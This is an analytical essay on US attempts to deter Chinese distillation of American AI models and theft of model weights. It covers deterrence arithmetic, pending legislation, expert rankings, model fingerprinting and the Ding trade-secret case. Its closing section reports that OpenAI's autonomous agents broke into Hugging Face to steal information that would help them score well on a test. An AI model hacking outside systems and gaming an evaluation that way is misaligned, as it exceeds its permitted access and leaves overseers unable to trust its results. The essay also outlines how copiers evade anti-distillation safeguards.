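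Congress had not passed the Model Theft Act by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. If the Act does not pass before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Under a newer bill, introduced on 22 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would define distillation attacks and develop ways of stopping them. The standards would be voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

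Washington did act on computing power. Its licensing rule for overseas data centres with Chinese clients took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing had threatened countermeasures over the new curbs earlier that week, but Xi hugged Trump at the airport, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the warmth as an attempt to keep the dispute from worsening. The Chinese account of the talks did not mention chip controls, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Trump said the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no sign of when the two governments would negotiate them.

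### Did the copying stop?

The three agencies do not date the copying precisely enough to compare the months before and after the April memorandum. Their latest examples are Moonshot's use of Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and Z.AI's extraction of billions of tokens "by mid-2026." Z.AI took the tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

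One of Beijing's arguments helps to date the Moonshot case. According to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry complained in July that American officials were ignoring how close together leading American and Chinese models had been released. The ministry meant that there had been little time to copy. If that was true of Fable 5 and Kimi K3, any copying must have happened shortly before July, and so probably after the White House had promised to act.

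A delay at Z.AI is better evidence. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the model fell behind schedule partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If the report is right, Z.AI was still trying to copy models months after Bessent's warning, because the safeguards would not have delayed a company that had given up copying. It would also mean that denial slowed Z.AI after the threat of punishment had failed to. However, the account of the cause comes from a single unnamed person.

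The defences reduce the quality of what copiers get as well as blocking access. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing a conversation's history, an ability they could exploit to extract Claude's reasoning. The agencies also suggest sending suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. Copiers then can't be sure that the answers they paid for are good, and the agencies report that some Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such tactics.

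Chip controls should take longer to have an effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation mainly affect the later refinement of a model. Limits on rented computing power affect the large training runs that come before it. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the usual six-month gap between the company's major releases could grow to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas computing.

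Scarcer chips may also make copying more attractive, because a developer with less computing power gains more from shortcuts in training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and then reuse it in training.

### Why the threat did so little

The memorandum had little time to work. A company can use data it collected before April in models it releases months later, so a copied ability in a summer model is poor evidence that the company ignored the memorandum. But timing does not explain why American safeguards were still delaying Z.AI in the autumn.

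The gain from copying was probably large, though people disagree about how large. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Just Security supports strong penalties but concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any one company. Z.AI's releases give some support to both views. The company could not finish GLM-5.5 on time, but on 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three times as large because of a new design.

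The condition for deterrence shows how the gain and the credibility of the threat work together. Suppose that copying is worth 10 to a company and the penalty would cost it 40. American officials have accused companies by name, so put the chances of detection and attribution at 0.9 each. The threat deters if the company thinks the chance of a response is above

10 / (0.9 × 0.9 × 40) ≈ 0.31

If copying is worth 20, the chance of punishment has to be above 0.62 to deter it. A Chinese company that had watched the administration leave DeepSeek off the blacklist might reasonably have guessed 0.1, which would make the expected punishment only 3.2.

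Weak credibility is therefore the best explanation, even if the gain was modest. The government could have acted without a new law, since officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens American security or foreign policy interests to put it on the Entity List. They said publicly that they had evidence, but then held three summits with Xi in a year without using the list against distillation.

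Bessent's threat of the Entity List could not deter Z.AI, which the United States had already put on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. The agencies' claim that Z.AI later copied billions of tokens suggests that the penalty is bearable. Research cited by Just Security shows that some listed Chinese companies set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

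The dispute over whether distillation is wrong did matter, chiefly in dealings between the two governments. In Chengdu, Chinese officials defended the technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. That answer was easy to give because the offence was undefined. A government could not defend stealing a weights file as standard industry practice, so this part of the failure would be less likely to recur with weight theft. But the doubts about whether the United States would punish a Chinese company would apply equally there.

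### How much to spell out

Much of the American debate has been about whether to announce particular penalties. In March Just Security published a three-stage plan of punishment. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If they carried on, it would bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and freeze the assets of individual engineers and of the intermediaries who run the fraudulent accounts. In the last stage it would freeze the assets of the AI companies themselves and threaten foreign firms that did business with them. At each stage it would state what the companies had to do to end the pressure.

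The plan makes the consequences of continuing clearer than "a range of measures" does, and offers more assurance. It recommends a new presidential order for the later stages. The order Obama signed in 2015 might already cover distillation, but it provides only for freezing assets, with no milder steps.

In a second article, on the April measures, the same author defended making some penalties discretionary. The Model Theft Act would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible, and would create a public list of them. A committee of officials would then have to vote on whether to put them on the Entity List. The president "may" also freeze their property but would not have to. The author argues that this discretion creates leverage because a president can delay a penalty, attach conditions to it or trade it for something in negotiations, none of which a mandatory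 sanction would allow.

The two positions are compatible, since a government can publish the penalties and still choose when to impose them. But that discretion gives a president leverage only if the target expects him to impose them. In 2026 the administration could have done so and repeatedly chose to wait. Miller's work on nuclear sanctions is more encouraging about penalties written into law, which deterred states that depended on the United States. Chinese developers also depend on the United States for chips and for the models they copy. The Act's compulsory vote would at least force officials to make a decision they have been able to postpone.

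Any penalty would also burden American companies, which gives Chinese developers another reason to doubt the threat. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers, and firms that have built products on freely available Chinese models could end up dealing with a sanctioned company.

Other critics worry more about how the Act defines the offence. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports concerns that the Act relies too heavily on breaches of AI companies' terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. The public list might also rest on those companies' own accusations. The suggested remedy is to limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence in each case. That would give Chinese developers a red line they could recognise and protect researchers who use distillation legitimately.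 It would also leave a loophole, because a developer who bought other people's conversation logs would not need a fraudulent account.

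## A proposed American policy to deter the theft of model weights

The American warnings of 2026 concerned distillation, and the government has made no comparable threat about stolen weights. Gekker and colleagues, writing in July 2026, found no clear government commitment to protect frontier models or to punish anyone who attacks them. A foreign intelligence service might therefore decide that stealing model weights is worth the risk. To deter such theft, Gekker and colleagues propose a national strategy that pairs a largely classified internal policy with a less specific public declaration.

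Officials would use the internal policy to match responses to different hostile acts, from stealing weights to sabotaging a data centre or coercing an AI company's staff. They would derive the declaration from this policy, telling other states where the red lines are but keeping most of the possible responses secret.

Their main argument is that the United States will probably respond anyway if a rival steals a valuable model, so it should declare this beforehand. Otherwise it would face a confrontation without having had any chance of preventing the theft. A strategy needs no new technology, but no government office is currently responsible for writing one. The State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies would all have to take part.

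The internal policy could matter more than the declaration, because officials who had already agreed on a response would find it harder to postpone acting, as officials did with DeepSeek. But a foreign government can't read a classified policy, so it will judge the threat mainly by what Washington did last time.

### How the experts scored it

The proposal came out of a consultation by researchers at RAND and Irregular, an AI security company. They interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then attended a workshop, where they suggested more projects and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.

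The deterrence strategy was among the ten most important of the 68 resulting projects. The paper's tables rank it first, with a score of 46.89, although its section label ranks it tenth.

The strategy ranked first partly because of how the ratings were scored. The researchers turned a rating of 5 into 100 points and a rating of 4 into only 10, so a few top ratings could greatly raise a project's score. Only one set of ratings fits the strategy's published average: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2, from nine people. The plain average of those ratings is 4.0. The same method gives 4.3 for the runner-up, sharing threat intelligence with AI companies, so the two would swap places on the original scale. The experts also disagreed more about the strategy than about the average project.

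The specialists rated a one-line description, which gave "committing to sanctions in response to model weight theft" as an example. An expert author developed the full proposal later. The ranking is therefore decent evidence that specialists want some declared penalty for weight theft, but weak evidence that they want the penalty to be vague.

### The tensions in the proposal

Gekker and colleagues accept that the declaration has to be believable without restricting the government's options, and that the response has to hurt the thief without provoking escalation. The strategy must also specify how the government will act when it is confident which state is responsible but that state denies it.

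Private ownership also complicates the strategy. The weights belong to companies, some of which do business abroad and could be hurt by a confrontation. The strategy would have to define what these companies owe the government and what help the government owes them against a hostile state.

By declaring the weights a strategic asset, the government might also signal to rivals that they are worth stealing, and perhaps that it doubts its ability to protect them. This risk is probably small by now, because a presidential memorandum made protecting American AI from foreign spies official policy in October 2024, and newspapers have since reported how weak the companies' defences are.

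### A weights file goes missing

The policy would have to deal with cases like the following hypothetical one. Suppose an AI company's security team discovers that one of the company's servers sent about a terabyte of data, the size of its best model, to a rented machine abroad over 60 days, and that the transfer ended three weeks ago. Nobody noticed it at the time because the average rate was 1.5 megabits a second, less than a single high-definition video stream.

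The company knows how much data left, where it went first and whose account sent it. It can't read the data, because the intruder encrypted it, so the terabyte could be the weights or a large set of customer records. Even if it is the weights, the copy may be incomplete, or the company may have stored the file encrypted, in which case the thief also needs the key. The employee whose account sent the data may be the thief or may just have had their password stolen.

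A company that suspects its weights were stolen will want to know more before it tells anyone, because news of a theft would alarm its customers and investors, and a false alarm would be embarrassing. Two more weeks could easily pass before it calls the government. A reporting deadline, agreed with the companies in advance, might be the most useful part of the strategy. The government could also find out first, by spying on the thief, and would then have to decide whether warning the company was worth the risk of exposing its source.

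Next, investigators try to identify the culprit. Suppose they begin by giving a 50 percent chance to a particular foreign intelligence service, 30 percent to a criminal group and 20 percent to an employee acting alone. They then find that the service used the same rented machine in an earlier operation. They would expect to find this 60 percent of the time if the service was guilty, 20 percent if criminals were (since criminals rent from the same suppliers) and 5 percent if it was the employee. The chance that the service did it is now

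0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.81

A government that always acted at this level of confidence would accuse the wrong party almost one time in five. It might accept that error rate for a private protest but not for public sanctions.

By now the thief has had the file for more than a month. The remaining responses differ in the kinds of knowledge they require and in their effects.

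| Response | What the government needs to know | What it could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| **Private protest or expelling diplomats** | Who did it, to its own satisfaction | Make the next theft less attractive |
| **Sanctions on companies that use the copy** | Which companies have it | Reduce the profit from the theft |
| **Tighter limits on chips** | Who is likely to run the model | Limit how widely the thief can use it |
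| **Prosecution** | Enough to convince a jury, and where to arrest the suspect | Discourage other insiders |
| **Hacking the thief's computers to delete the file** | Where every copy is | Little, if one copy survives |

Sanctions and chip limits can remove part of the thief's gain, because a stolen model is worth little until someone runs it, and it loses value as better models appear. In the earlier example, with a 0.6 chance of detection, the thief expected to lose 8.4 and gain 10, so the threat failed. If the response also removed half the gain, the expected loss would rise to about 9.5, still below the gain of 10.

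### Recognising a stolen model

Even if investigators never find out who took the weights, they might recognise the model when someone uses it. Researchers call this fingerprinting. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts the methods by the access they require. Some compare the weights of two models directly, which can give strong evidence of a match but requires a copy of the suspect model's weights. Others only ask the suspect model chosen questions and compare its answers with those of the original.

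A careful thief would alter the stolen copy before using it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Vasilakos, 2026) describes a fingerprint drawn from a model's internal computations. In tests on several families of models, the fingerprint could still distinguish related models from unrelated ones after further training, compression, merging with other models and deliberate attempts to defeat it. Each fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, so a company could easily deposit one with the government before any theft. A company can also plant a hidden mark in its weights, but *AttnDiff* (2026) points out that the mark can't identify a copy stolen before the company added it.

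Similar answers are much weaker evidence. *DistDNA* (2026), which presents a method for comparing models' answers, warns against alleging that weights were copied based on similar responses alone. False matches are a particular risk when the suspect model's true source is not among the models the investigator compares. Distillation makes the problem worse, because a model trained on Claude's answers may resemble Claude even if nobody stole Claude's weights.

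Fingerprinting therefore works best against a thief who publishes the model. A company that publicly released the weights of a disguised copy would give investigators what they needed. But an intelligence service could run the model in a closed data centre to write malicious software or analyse intercepts, and investigators would have neither weights nor outputs to examine. A match also identifies only the current user, who may have bought the file from someone else. The threat would be more useful if it covered anyone who knowingly used stolen weights, as Obama's 2015 order did for trade secrets.

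### What the companies' defences can stop

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, defines five levels of security. A company at level one can keep out amateurs, and one at level two can keep out professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level three should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level four is meant to stop routine operations by the leading state hacking services, and level five is meant to stop the operations those services treat as a top priority.

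More than two years later, the leading American companies are still in the middle of the scale. Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report based on two people familiar with the matter. Both companies are therefore vulnerable to capable states. Anthropic said countering them would take more investment and cooperation between government and industry, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some other developers had made no public security commitments.

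These ratings are the best argument for a declared threat, because a threat could influence the states that the defences cannot keep out. They also show how much denial could add. If better security made one attempt in five fail in the example where the threat did not deter the theft, the expected gain would fall to 8, below the expected loss, and the same threat would deter it. This assumes that a failed attempt is as likely to bring punishment as a successful one. The security improvement could be simple. If the company in the invented case had limited unexplained outgoing traffic to a gigabyte a day, copying the file would have taken nearly three years, and the model would have been obsolete before the thief had all of it.

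Stronger protection takes effort, however, and tighter access controls slow research, so a company that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also rated confidential computing, which shields weights inside secure hardware while a chip is using them, as highly important, and they disagreed about it much less than about deterrence. But confidential computing scored 0.02 for cost-effectiveness and a tamper-proof module for storing weights scored 0.03, while the deterrence strategy scored 0.18. This measure divides a project's importance by the effort it needs and by the number of existing efforts plus one. A declaration scores higher because it is easier to write than secure hardware is to build, or because fewer people are already working on it. The measure does not test whether a declaration would work.

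### The Ding case

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, and none at a leading developer appears to have come to light since. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because an owner may not have noticed a theft or may have chosen not to disclose it.

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved the machines that train models. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he spent almost a year copying more than 1,000 confidential files about its AI supercomputers to his personal account on Google's cloud service. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said an intern used his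 identification card to make it seem he was at his office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that prosecutors had to show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, and the judge found too little evidence of this. Ding applied to a talent programme backed by that government later in 2023, but the ruling concerned what he knew while he was taking the files.

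On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

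This might not deter an engineer considering a similar theft. A year in prison is a serious penalty, but a founder who expects to build a large company on stolen technology might risk it. Ding was also within reach of an American court, while foreign intelligence officers usually are not.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus (an incubator that had bought a stake in Zhisuan) and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from a significant theft of trade secrets. That accusation did not depend on any link to Beijing, so the sanctions could go ahead even though the espionage case had collapsed. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in reply but did not specify them, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

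The sanctions show that the United States will sometimes punish Chinese companies over AI secrets, which its treatment of DeepSeek gave reason to doubt. But Zhisuan was a start-up, and punishing it was far less risky than punishing a national champion would be. The response also came more than four years after Ding's first upload, by which time a model stolen in 2022 would have been of little use.

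### Criminals, insiders and AI agents

A declaration addressed to foreign governments may do little to deter a thief who doesn't work for one. In October 2026 criminals twice broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed the first attack on a well-known group seeking money. In the second, hackers got in through an outside cloud provider and reached datasets and other AI-related data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the material exposed in the breaches included partly built AI models. These breaches are the closest public case to a weight theft, although the reports do not establish that the hackers took a complete model.

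The United States cannot lodge a diplomatic protest with a criminal group or sanction its economy. But the group would need a buyer, because few criminals have enough chips to make much use of a frontier model, and buyers are easier to threaten. In February 2026 the State Department imposed its first sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against trade-secret theft. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies the targets as the Russian broker Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The stolen secrets were hacking tools that came from an insider, Peter Williams, a former executive at the defence contractor L3Harris who had pleaded guilty the year before. Similar sanctions could make stolen weights harder to sell, but they would not deter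 a state that wanted the model for itself and was willing to pay criminals to steal it.

Hacking by AI agents may make it even harder to identify the culprit. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from beginning to end. According to DW, Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue said the company had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. The following Tuesday OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), they had been trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test.

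Hugging Face had correctly guessed the kind of culprit, but the public confirmation came from OpenAI. A foreign intelligence service would not volunteer such a confirmation. Investigators may also find few of the clues that human attackers usually leave, such as their working hours. An agent that runs on a commercial model leaves records with the model's provider, but a state can avoid this by using its own model or a stolen one.

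The attack also showed that identifying the attacker doesn't establish who, if anyone, ordered the attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory during a test and copied its weights, Beijing would have good evidence against the company and little reason to believe that nobody had given the order. It could also cite an American declaration that the theft of weights deserves a response.
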